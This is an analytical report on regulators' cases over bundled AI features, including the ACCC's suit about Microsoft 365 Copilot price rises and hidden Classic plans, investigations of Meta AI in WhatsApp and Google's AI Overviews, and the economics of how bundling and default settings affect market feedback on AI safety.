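Microsoft announced the change in Australia on 31 October 2024. The annual Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Existing subscribers paid the new price from their next renewal, and most of those in this dispute renewed automatically.

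Microsoft also offered subscribers "Classic" plans, which kept the existing features, without Copilot, at the old price. According to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), subscribers could find these plans only by opening their account settings, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. People who wanted to keep Word had little reason to start cancelling.

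The ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in October 2025, alleging that they had misled about 2.7 million customers. Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Microsoft Corporation & Anor* lists three messages that the ACCC alleges were false: that subscribers had to accept Copilot, that they had to pay more, and that their only alternative was to cancel.

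The ACCC's case is based on a blog post and two emails. The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a Personal plan on 19 April 2024. On 9 January 2025, Microsoft emailed the subscriber to say that AI features were coming and the price would rise to A$159. On 13 April it wrote again to say it would charge the new price unless the subscriber cancelled. Neither email mentioned the Classic plan, and the subscription renewed on 19 April.

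iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported that customers had only seven days' warning of the increase. The ACCC's own example includes an email three months earlier, so the main complaint is about what Microsoft left out. iTnews also quoted the regulator's claim that hiding Classic "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration". If the ACCC proves this, the case will be a clear example of a company keeping its opt-out rate low by concealing the way out.

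If all 2.7 million subscribers had annual plans and paid the increase for one year, they paid between A$108 million and A$135 million extra in total. Some would have accepted Copilot at that price anyway, so the loss caused by any misleading message would be smaller. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit Microsoft gained. If the court cannot work out that benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

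### Microsoft's apology and defence

On 6 November 2025 Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers and admitted that it "fell short of [its] standards". It offered those who switched to Classic by 31 December a refund of the price difference, backdated to their first renewal after 30 November 2024.

Subscribers had to opt in to the refund, so those who missed the email or put off dealing with it stayed on the more expensive plan and got nothing back. The ACCC welcomed the offer but said it was not a settlement, according to the Australian law firm Maddocks, and continued its case.

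Microsoft has since filed a defence. As Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) explains, the company accepts that neither the blog post nor the emails mentioned Classic, but denies that this was misleading. It makes four main arguments:

- Regular improvement is "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot was a normal development of the product.
- Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary plan without new AI features for people about to leave, so the cancellation page was the right place for it.
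- The emails told subscribers that they could manage or cancel their subscriptions.
- A support article and another blog post, both from January 2025, explained that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time.

The first argument has some merit, since software subscribers expect changes. But it only explains why Microsoft added Copilot, not why Microsoft left a cheaper option out of its emails about the price. The January post shows that Classic was not a secret, though far more subscribers probably read an email about their bill than a company blog.

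The second argument is hard to reconcile with the apology, in which Microsoft said it could have been clearer about the plan without AI to subscribers in general, "not just to those who opted to cancel". The apology does not prove that Microsoft broke the law, but it makes it harder to argue that the cancellation page was the natural place for the offer. Maddocks, a law firm, expects Microsoft to have difficulty persuading the court. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

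Microsoft also let subscribers disable Copilot from January 2025, but this did not move them to a cheaper plan, so they could still be paying the price that included it.

### Investigations in the United Kingdom and Italy

In January 2025 Microsoft extended the change to other countries, including the UK. According to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, existing British subscribers got Copilot at no extra cost until their current term ended, then moved to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. New customers could no longer buy the Personal and Family plans without AI.

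The table shows annual prices, with the British figures from Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (2026).

| Plan | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Personal, UK | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |
| Family, UK | £79.99 | £104.99 | 31% |

On 29 July 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced an investigation into whether Microsoft gave customers clear information before they renewed. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that the CMA is examining the marketing of the plans, not the technology. Unlike the ACCC, the CMA has not alleged that Microsoft hid Classic in the cancellation process. Microsoft said it was reviewing the concerns and would work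 with the regulator.

The ACCC has to persuade a court that a company broke consumer law, while the CMA has been able to decide this itself since April 2025 and can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The CMA has made no finding against Microsoft and plans its next update by the end of 2026, according to its *Microsoft* (2026).

The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened its own investigation in June. It was concerned that Microsoft appeared to have informed consumers piecemeal, without making the addition of AI clear enough, and to have put them on a more expensive plan "by default" unless they withdrew. It is considering whether consumers had enough information to decide whether to renew, and whether the way Microsoft informed them was an aggressive practice that restricted their freedom of choice.

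An auditor can check a bundled price by comparing the last bill before AI was added with the first one after. The auditor should also find out whether a version without AI exists, whether the renewal notice lists it with its price, and what happens to a customer who ignores the notice. Any limits on the version without AI should be checked too. Microsoft's Classic plans, for example, include security updates but may not get new features, and the company intends to discontinue them eventually.

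### The legal test for tying

The Microsoft 365 cases are about information, so Microsoft could comply by describing the choices properly. Tying law can require a company to separate two products. In the EU, tying can be an abuse of a dominant position under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A regulator has to answer four questions:

1. Are there two products? The usual evidence is that customers want one without the other, or that other companies sell the second product separately.
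2. Does the company have market power in the first product? EU law requires dominance, meaning that the company can act largely without worrying about competitors and customers.
3. Do customers lack a real choice to get the first product without the second?
4. Can the practice harm competition, for example by denying rivals the users they need?

The company can still defend itself by showing an objective justification, such as a technical benefit it could not achieve in a less restrictive way.

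The EU's General Court applied this test to Windows Media Player in 2007. Microsoft argued that the player cost nothing extra and that people could use another one. The court held that customers still had no choice, because they could not get Windows without the player. The same reasoning could apply to a free AI assistant that users can ignore but not remove.

The remedy in that case was much less effective than the ruling. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without the player, but Microsoft charged the same price for both versions and hardly anyone bought the one without it. In a later case about Teams, its workplace chat and video program, Microsoft promised in 2025 to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price. A separate version is more useful to customers when it costs less.

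The Commission's 2018 decision on Google's Android phones deals more directly with defaults. Google required phone makers that wanted its app store to also install its search app and browser. In 2022 the General Court largely upheld the decision, accepting that people tend to stay with pre-installed apps and that rivals could not easily overcome this advantage.

American law has similar elements, but courts are more cautious about ruling against software bundles. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that judges must weigh the benefits of adding a function to a platform like Windows against the harm to competition, rather than treating the combination as automatically illegal.

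Copilot in Microsoft 365 would be a mixed case under the EU test. Customers can get AI assistants elsewhere, which suggests that Copilot and Microsoft 365 are separate products. But existing subscribers could choose the Classic plan, which weakens the claim that they had no choice, at least if they knew about the plan. That claim is stronger for new subscribers.

The CMA is considering a different approach to Microsoft's business software, which is to give the company "strategic market status". This would allow the CMA to set rules for Microsoft without first proving an abuse. It began investigating in May 2026, asking among other things whether bundling and default settings limit business customers' choices. In October it proposed to designate Microsoft, citing barriers to switching, and it is also looking at bundling and rivals to Copilot (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight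 under CMA proposal*). The consultation has closed, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*). Designation would not by itself change any default, because the CMA would still have to write a specific rule.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. All four questions of the tying test arise:

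- People use messaging apps without assistants and assistants without messaging apps, so there is good evidence of two products.
- WhatsApp is hard to leave because a user's friends, family and colleagues are on it, which supports a finding of market power.
- Users can ignore Meta AI but cannot remove it altogether, much like Windows Media Player.
- Harm to competition is the hardest element. Meta could point out that far more Americans use ChatGPT than Meta AI, although only Meta AI comes with WhatsApp. The Italian authority's concern was about the future, because an assistant that learns from its users may become harder to replace.

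The authorities got a simpler case in October 2025, when Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses to exclude companies whose main product is a general AI chatbot. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which people could message like any other contact, would have to leave WhatsApp, while Meta AI stayed. Meta said it had built the service for businesses to talk to customers, and that chatbots strained it.

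In December the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order similar temporary measures. Meta responded in March by offering to let rival chatbots use WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid a fee. The offer did not settle the matter, because a high enough fee can also keep rivals out. Neither authority had made a final decision by then, so anyone relying on these cases should check for later decisions.

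The temporary measures would help someone who wants to use ChatGPT in WhatsApp, but not someone who wants no AI there. The Commission's case is about rivals' access, so Meta could satisfy the Commission and still keep its own assistant in every user's search bar. Only the original Italian complaint challenges Meta's decision to put the assistant there.

### AI answers in Google Search

The Commission opened an investigation into Google's AI answers in December 2025. It is asking whether Google uses publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI.

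If searchers brought a tying complaint against Google, the dispute would be about whether AI Overviews are a separate product from search, because Google's dominance in search is well established and people cannot permanently turn overviews off. ChatGPT's popularity suggests that people want AI answers separately from a search engine. Google would reply that overviews are part of search, as it already does when it compares them with knowledge panels. The complainants would also have to show harm to competition, since annoyance or wrong answers would not be enough.

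The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025, and included AI Overviews and AI Mode in the designation. On 3 June 2026 it ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would make the controls available worldwide.

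The order lets publishers block their articles from AI Overviews but gives searchers no choice. If a newspaper blocks its articles, its readers will still see overviews that Google has written from other websites. The order could make some answers worse if careful publishers withdraw and Google relies on weaker sources. It could also improve them if the threat of withdrawal leads Google to negotiate with those publishers. Nobody appears to have measured either effect yet.

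On 23 September 2026 the CMA began consulting on an updated "user choice" requirement for Google. It has published the responses and is analysing them, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026). Despite its name, the requirement may not let people turn off AI Overviews. An earlier proposal, in January, concerned choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine on Android phones and in Chrome. If the updated version has the same purpose, someone who picks Google will still get AI Overviews. It is unclear whether the requirement covers AI features in any other way, so a company should check the definitions in the final text before planning for an off switch.

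### Default assistants under the Digital Markets Act and in the United States

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let people easily uninstall apps that aren't essential to the operating system, and easily change defaults that steer them to the gatekeeper's own services. Gatekeepers must also show people a choice screen for search engines, browsers and virtual assistants that the Commission has designated.

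The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, did not include any virtual assistants, so the choice-screen duty did not initially apply to assistants like Gemini or Siri. The uninstall rule also suits an app better than a feature spread through an operating system. A user can delete the Copilot app from Windows, but Apple Intelligence has no single app to delete. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google must open Android functions used by Gemini to rival AI services. Opening these functions would make it easier to replace Gemini with another assistant, but would not require Google to offer a phone without an assistant.

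In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies, issued in September 2025, also cover the Gemini app. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or Gemini, or require phone makers to install them in order to get access to its app store. It can still pay to be the default, though Mehta later limited such contracts to one year. He refused to require choice screens. Google appealed in January 2026.

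These rules cover which company's assistant a phone or browser offers first. They do not stop Google from showing AI Overviews in its own search engine.

### What these cases can do for safety

A successful case could make AI easier to refuse. If companies had to name the cheaper plan in every renewal notice, more people could avoid both the extra charge and the AI's mistakes. Giving rivals access could also help people who want a more accurate or more private assistant than the one that came with their phone or messaging app.

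None of these cases is about whether the AI is reliable. The ACCC can win without showing that Copilot made an error, and Microsoft could have avoided much of the complaint by adding a sentence about Classic to its emails. Meta could open WhatsApp to every rival assistant even if all of them, and its own, gave dangerous medical advice. A fine, a settlement or a decision in the company's favour over price or access is therefore no evidence that a feature is safe.

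Measures that help rivals can also create security risks. If a phone must give other companies' assistants the same access to messages and apps as its own, more software can read private data, and each assistant needs its own protection against prompt injection. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence in the EU in 2024, saying that the Digital Markets Act's requirement to work with rivals' products put privacy and security at risk. Apple also benefits commercially from keeping rivals out, so a regulator should ask a company making this argument to identify the attack it fears and explain why letting users grant permission to each assistant would not be enough.

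## Judging whether the market would reveal an unsafe feature

Competition authorities don't test whether an AI feature is safe, but customers might seem to do so through market feedback, the information a company gets about a product when people buy it, refuse it, leave it or complain about it. If a brand of toaster gives people electric shocks, for example, shoppers avoid it and the maker learns of the problem from its sales.

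Bundling can interrupt this feedback. When a company sells AI as a separate product, people who find it unsafe don't buy it. When the same AI comes with software they need, they keep using the software, so the company doesn't lose them as customers. How far this argument holds depends on whether users can notice the harm and what happens when they complain.

### A worked example

Suppose an office suite, at its current price, is worth $100 a year more to a user than the next best one. The company adds an AI feature that gives this user $10 of benefit and $25 of expected harm a year. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so $25 could be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $25,000 because a summary left out a deadline.

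A user who knew all this would value the feature at −$15. If the company offered it separately, the user would refuse it even for free. But when the feature is bundled, the user still gains $85 by staying (100 + 10 − 25), so the company keeps the customer and its sales look the same as if the feature were harmless.

Now suppose the harm is so rare that the user perceives only $5 of it. This is realistic, because at 1 in 1,000 a year about 99% of users would go ten years without a loss. The feature now seems worth $5, so it would sell even on its own at a low price.

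| | User perceives all $25 of harm | User perceives only $5 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the feature seems to be worth | −$15 | $5 |
| If the company sells it separately | No sale at any price | A sale at up to $5 |
| If the company bundles it | The user stays and gains $85 | The user stays, believing the gain is $105 |
| Does bundling hide the harm? | Yes | No, because separate sales would not reveal it either |

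Bundling therefore hides harms that users notice, while harms too rare to notice are hidden either way.

Noticeable harm will drive some people out of a bundle. A user who values the suite at only $10 more than its rival would leave if a feature did them $15 worth of harm. If that difference in value were spread evenly across users from $0 to $100, 15% of them would leave, and the company would almost certainly notice. If it were spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, only 1.5% would leave, which the company could mistake for ordinary turnover. An assessor should therefore find out how hard the software is to replace before assuming that bundling hides harm.

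Beignon and colleagues write that leaving is hard because people may be unable to export their files in an open format or to work with coworkers who won't switch. They also argue that companies use AI features to justify higher subscription fees. The user in the example would also accept a $50 price rise, since it would still leave a gain of $35.

An off switch can restore much of the feedback. If turning the feature off takes effort worth less than $15, the informed user will do it, keep the full $100 of value, and appear in the opt-out rate. But people have to know about the switch, so a rate like Firefox's 1% is hard to interpret. The switch also does nothing about harm that users don't perceive.

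Sales also don't reflect harm to people other than the user. If a summariser exposes a letter from the user's sister, the sister is harmed, but the user may still think the feature is excellent.

### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which people can check before buying, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which they discover through use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which people can't judge even after use. Their examples included appendix removal, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

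Market feedback should work well for an email assistant's button, because users can see at once whether it is in the way. It should work fairly well for the assistant's drafts, because users will know within a week whether the drafts sound like them. It should work badly for omissions and security. Users who never open the original email will not find out that a summary omitted an important sentence, and users cannot tell whether an attacker could make the assistant leak their mail.

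George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Used-car sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and pushes the price down further.

The same could happen to AI safety. Suppose a carefully tested summariser is worth $20 to users and costs $12 to provide, while a poorly tested one is worth nothing and costs $2. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and think each equally likely, will pay at most $10. The company that tests carefully loses money at that price and has to cut its testing or withdraw the product.

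A large software company can pay for safety testing from the profits of its whole suite, so bundling could make AI safer than it would be if start-ups sold it separately. But customers who can't see the extra safety won't reward the company for it, so it needs some other reason to spend the money.

The sellers in Akerlof's model also knew the quality of what they were selling. A company may know almost as little as its customers about rare failures, because its tests can easily miss them.

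### What usage figures count

Companies that can't learn much from sales can look at usage, which they often cite as evidence of demand. But usage can rise without anyone deciding to use AI.

Some use is accidental. Beignon and colleagues found that Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar and pop-up suggestions, and whenever the user selected text. On Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, holding down the power button opens Gemini, so someone trying to switch off the phone may start it instead. The researchers expect such designs to attract clicks from people who are curious or make a mistake, but they didn't measure how many. A company can measure this by counting how often people close the assistant within a few seconds without typing anything.

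Other figures include people who received AI output without asking for it. In July 2025 Google reported more than 2 billion monthly users of AI Overviews. Since people can't turn the overviews off, this figure mainly measures how many people use Google Search. It is much more useful for estimating exposure to errors than for estimating demand.

The table shows how differently companies count AI users.

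| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2025 | Over 2 billion a month for AI Overviews | People who get an overview with their search results |
| Meta, May 2025 | 1 billion a month for Meta AI | Use across all of Meta's apps, including those that put the assistant in the search bar |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Over 150 million a month for its "family of Copilots and agents" | Users of several products together, including tools for programmers and security staff |
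| Microsoft, July 2026 | Over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot | Licences that organisations have bought, whether or not anyone uses them |

The pooled Microsoft figure comes from the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), which noted that Microsoft had not yet disclosed sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. Microsoft first did so in January 2026. According to *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), it had 15 million paid seats among 450 million commercial subscribers, or about 3%. The count excluded home subscribers, whose plans had included Copilot since the price rise, and office workers using the more basic Copilot Chat.

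CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reported that the number of paid seats had passed 30 million by July. Microsoft 365 had 470 million paid seats in October, according to Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026). On these figures, paid uptake was a little over 6%.

Paid seats are the best of these measures of demand, because employers can choose whether to pay extra for Copilot on top of Microsoft 365. The number of paid seats doubled in six months, which is good evidence that many employers expect Copilot to be worth the money. The 94% of seats without paid Copilot are not evidence that employers consider it unsafe, because employers may find it too expensive or have no use for it.

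Even this measure is becoming harder to interpret. In 2026 Microsoft introduced E7, a licence that combines Copilot with security and management products. By October it had sold millions of E7 seats. If Microsoft counts those seats in its Copilot total, some of the growth comes from customers who wanted other parts of the package.

*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft gave no new user total in October, but said daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. That is rapid growth, but a fivefold rise could be from 1 million users to 5 million or from 10 million to 50 million. CRN reported that Microsoft also describes a customer as having "high usage" when about 80% of its users are active in a month, so an employee who opens Copilot once a month could count as active.

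Revenue can mislead in the same way. Microsoft's home subscription revenue grew 22% in the quarter ending in June 2026, and the company expected further growth, partly because of the earlier price rise. In the worked example, revenue would also rise if the company raised its price and the user stayed despite disliking the AI.

A new default may soon affect another of Microsoft's figures. From 1 December 2026, small businesses with Copilot licences have usage-based billing switched on, so they pay for some AI services by how much they use. Millward reports a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which the firm that manages the licence can reduce to zero. Microsoft had just announced that the number of customers consuming credits was up by more than 75% in a quarter, and later increases will partly reflect the default. But customers notice unexpected bills, so the change could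 also produce many complaints.

### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining to get it improved, which he called voice. When customers leave, sales fall, but the company may not know why. Complaints give reasons, though the people who complain may not be typical customers. The bundling argument concerns customers leaving, so even if it holds, the company may still learn of problems through complaints.

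Hirschman found cases in which being able to leave made things worse. Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient although lorries were taking its business. The government covered its losses, so losing customers did it little harm, and the customers who would have complained most forcefully had already gone. People may therefore complain more about software they can't leave, because its most demanding users are still there. But the company also has less reason to act on those complaints. Windows, which has more than a billion users, is a test case.

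### What Microsoft changed in Windows in 2026

In March 2026, Microsoft promised to remove "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with those in Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots. It made the promise in *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter from Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, who said that his team had spent several months analysing feedback. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) reported that the promise followed months of criticism.

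Microsoft kept at least part of this promise quickly. By 1 May, it had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Photos and the Snipping Tool, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026). In Notepad, it replaced the Copilot icon with a label reading "Writing Tools", which is clearer but leaves the AI in place. Many of the year's wider improvements went first to volunteer testers, and Microsoft planned to release them more broadly in the autumn, according to *Windows quality* (2026).

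In August Microsoft withdrew a test version of the taskbar that replaced the ordinary search box with Copilot. Microsoft said the withdrawal was temporary, to "incorporate your feedback", but Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* noted that the company didn't say what the feedback was. Microsoft was merging its home and work Copilot apps at the time, which may have been the main reason.

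TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* reported that in October Microsoft removed Copilot commands from the right-click menu for files, including those for summarising and comparing documents. Claessens (2026), in *Microsoft continue de faire le tri dans Windows 11*, counted eight commands and noted that the functions remained available elsewhere.

That month's news also covered additions. The annual Windows update, 26H2, added an AI agent to the Settings app that people with the Home and Pro editions can't turn off (Miranda, *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, 2026; Qué!, *Windows 11 mete más IA en su actualización de 2026*, 2026). *Microsoft continue de maintenir des fonctionnalités IA sous Windows 11*, from the French site Developpez, described strong reactions, particularly from owners of Copilot+ PCs, and calls to switch to the free operating system Linux.

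Complaints therefore achieved something without a mass departure from Windows, which counts against the strongest version of the bundling argument. But the changes were mostly to buttons, labels and menus, which users see every day and can easily explain their annoyance with. None was a response to a wrong summary or a security flaw. Complaints can also take a long time to work. In *Windows 11 is dropping its worst OneDrive dark pattern*, Parmar (2026) reported that, after years of protest, Microsoft would finally let people fully opt out of backing up their files to its OneDrive storage service.

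Complaints may not have been the only cause either. Directions on Microsoft (2026) suggested that two events early in the year had pushed the Windows team to act. A faulty update broke many PCs, and holiday sales data showed that AI features and Copilot+ PCs had not increased sales of new Windows computers.

The Copilot+ PC was the closest Microsoft came to selling Windows AI separately. Buyers could choose a computer with or without a chip for running AI, and Microsoft could see which they chose. By September, Microsoft was no longer using the Copilot+ name to market its latest Surface computers, according to Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*. Weak sales suggest that shoppers saw little reason to pay for the AI, but they don't show that anyone thought it was dangerous.

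### Complaints from people who can judge

Some complaints have exposed less visible problems. Microsoft delayed Recall and made it opt-in after security specialists examined how it stored data. Apple suspended its news summaries after the BBC complained about a false headline. Ordinary users could not have checked Recall's storage, and many who saw the headline had no immediate reason to doubt it. In both cases, the critics knew enough to recognise the fault and had an audience large enough to embarrass the company.

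Enzor-DeMeo writes that Mozilla brought forward Firefox's AI off switch after a public backlash, and also because he was tired of seeing AI everywhere himself. Firefox users can install another browser in minutes, so Mozilla had good reason to take their complaints seriously. People whose employer runs on Microsoft 365 have no such alternative.

### Why the company might find out anyway

A wide release produces more reports of problems. Suppose a feature fails seriously once in a million uses, and users report one failure in 100. With 100 million uses a day, the feature fails 100 times a day and users report one of those failures, so the company has ten reports after ten days. An opt-in version with 3 million uses a day would take about 11 months to produce ten.

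The tenth report arrives much sooner in the default-on version, but in both versions about 1,000 failures occur before it. If the company then needs a week to fix the fault, another 700 failures occur in the default-on version and 21 in the opt-in one. People who never asked for the feature may also report fewer of its mistakes, since they may not realise that AI was responsible.

Established companies have more to lose from a scandal than start-ups do. Akerlof considered brand names one way markets cope with hidden quality, because customers disappointed by one product may stop buying the brand's others. Bundling increases this threat, since a serious AI failure could damage the reputation of the whole suite. But a company's reputation suffers only if someone traces the harm to it, and fear of a scandal can also encourage a company to keep a failure quiet.

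Business customers are better placed than individuals to notice problems and refuse a feature. Many have security staff, can test a feature before allowing it, and spend enough for the software company to listen. Customers were the first to report that Copilot was using confidential emails in January 2026. But their ability to refuse is limited. In June Microsoft began installing the Copilot app along with Office updates on business computers outside the EU, according to Ferra.ru's *Microsoft вернула ИИ-помощника Copilot в Windows 11, но не в Европе* (2026), a short second-hand report. Administrators could block it, but the settings were in several places. A small firm without an administrator would probably get the app.

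A bundled assistant may use the same underlying model as a chatbot that people choose and pay for, so complaints about the chatbot's answers can also help improve the assistant. Those complaints won't reveal faults that come from connecting the model to someone's mail, as in EchoLeak.

Finally, companies have their own records. Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool, has audited more than 15 billion Copilot interactions, according to CRN. Records can show that a feature crashed, that people kept rewording a request, or that they deleted a draft. But a record that Copilot summarised a contract doesn't show whether it missed a clause. Someone would have to compare the summary with the contract, which may mean reading a customer's private documents. Microsoft reported its highest satisfaction scores yet for Copilot in both July and October, but these scores have the same weakness, because users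 who haven't noticed an omission can still give a high score.

### What could replace the missing information

Separate prices would reveal harms that users notice. If the company in the worked example offered its suite with and without AI at the same price, the informed user would choose the version without it and gain $100 instead of $85. By testing different price gaps, the company could learn how many people would pay for the AI and how many would want a discount to accept it. Microsoft's Classic plan could have provided this information if every renewal notice had listed it. But a user who notices only $5 of the harm would still choose the AI version.

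Companies could also publish figures that are harder to misread:

- The opt-out rate, together with the share of users who know that the feature and its switch exist.
- The number of people who started the feature themselves and used it again the following week, separate from those who were only shown its output.
- The rate of serious errors in a random sample of real uses, with the size of the sample and the definition of "serious".

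The sample should come only from users who have agreed to let reviewers read their material, and it would still miss most rare failures.

Incident reports are better suited to rare harms. Doctors report suspected side effects of medicines to national regulators because no single doctor sees enough patients to recognise a rare one. In the worked example, each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious loss each year. With 50 million users, there would be 50,000 losses a year, and even if victims reported only one in 100, a regulator would have 500 reports. The public would need a way to report harm suffered by people who don't use the product, such as the sister whose letter leaked. The company would also have to publish how often its product is used, because otherwise the most popular product would look the most dangerous.

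Incident reports still depend on people realising that something went wrong. Outside testers can look for faults that nobody has noticed, as the researchers who found EchoLeak did. They can write the rare email that triggers a fault instead of waiting for one to arrive. If they test several products in the same way and publish the results, a careful company can prove that it is safer and charge for it, which helps with Akerlof's problem. The testers need to be independent of the companies and to repeat their tests after major updates, since a company can change its product overnight. They also need to test the whole product with mail and files connected, because a model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe once it can read someone's email.

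## Choosing between on, off and asking first

Outside tests and incident reports can show how a feature fails, but the company still has to choose a default. It should choose one for each function, because a single update may add a button, summarise mail, train a model on that mail and send replies. A blanket rule, like the off-by-default rule for addictive features that the European Commission considered and rejected, would be simpler. But it would treat a button the same as an assistant that sends mail.

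### Four questions for each function

Once a company knows which defaults the law allows, it can work through these questions in order.

1. How bad is a likely failure, and can the user reverse it? If a failure could be both serious and irreversible, like a message sent to the wrong person, the function should be off, and the user should confirm each action even after turning it on.
2. Does it affect anyone besides the user? The user cannot agree on other people's behalf, so a function that could seriously affect them, such as training a model on their emails, should stay off unless the company can get their agreement too.
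3. Does it read new data, or use old data in a new way? If so, the company should ask first, because turning the function off later does not undo the reading.
4. How many informed users would want it? This decides the remaining cases. If a large majority would want the function, it can be on, and if few would, it should be off. If opinion is divided, the company should ask.

The table applies the questions to an email service.

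| Function | Likely failure | Effect on other people | New data or use | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that opens the assistant | Clutter, which the user can remove | None | None | On |
| Summaries of every thread | A missed detail, still in the original | Small, if the software discards the text | All mail | Ask first |
| Training on mail | A model that has learned private details | Large, for everyone who wrote | All mail, for a new purpose | Off |
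| Sending replies | A wrong message that the user can't recall | Large, for recipients | All mail | Off, with confirmation of each reply |

### A model with invented figures

The fourth question needs some arithmetic, because a mistake in one direction may do more harm than a mistake in the other. Suppose 70% of users would want a function and gain 5 points each from having it, while 30% would not want it and lose 10 points each. Suppose also that only 10% of users change a setting, and that those who do lose 1 point through the effort. The loss is the average number of points by which users fall short of what they would have if they got the right setting without any effort.

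If the function is on, the loss falls on the 30% who don't want it. Nine in ten of them leave it on and lose 10, and the rest pay 1 to turn it off:

*0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1) = 2.73*

If the function is off, the loss falls on the 70% who would have liked it:

*0.7 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) = 3.22*

On is therefore slightly better. But if the harm is 20 points instead of 10, the loss with the function on rises to 5.43, and off is better. The two defaults are equally good when the harm is about 11.8 points.

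In the same model, with a harm of 10, switching the function on by default is better only if more than 66% of users want it. With a harm of 20, the threshold is 80%.

If answering takes as much effort as changing a setting and everyone chooses correctly, asking first loses 1 point per person. That is a smaller loss than under either default, but people make mistakes, and some say yes just to dismiss the question.

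| | Loss if the harm is 10 | Loss if the harm is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | 2.73 | 5.43 |
| Off by default | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Asking, and everyone chooses correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asking, and 10% choose wrongly | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Asking, and 60% click "yes" without reading | 2.80 | 4.60 |

With a moderate number of mistakes, asking is still the best choice. But if 60% of people click "yes" automatically, asking is slightly worse than on by default when the harm is 10, and much worse than off by default when the harm is 20. Repetition also reduces the advantage of asking, since asking the same person three times loses 3 points, which is more than the loss from leaving the function on.

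An easy off switch can work nearly as well as asking first. If three-quarters of the people who don't want the function turned it off straight away, the loss from having it on would fall to 0.98. This works for clutter or an annoying summary, but not for a function that does harm before anyone can turn it off.

The model leaves out losses to third parties, and including them can reverse the ranking of on and off. The function is used by 97% of accounts when it is on by default, 7% when it is off, and 70% when the company asks and everyone chooses correctly. If each active account adds a loss of 1 point for other people, the total losses with a harm of 10 rise to 3.70 for on, 3.29 for off and 1.70 for asking.

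### Forced choice in a pension plan

The best-known evidence on asking first comes from an American financial company that did it by accident. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to state on a form whether they wanted to join its pension plan, and about 95% returned the form within 30 days. It then moved to a telephone system, under which new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called.

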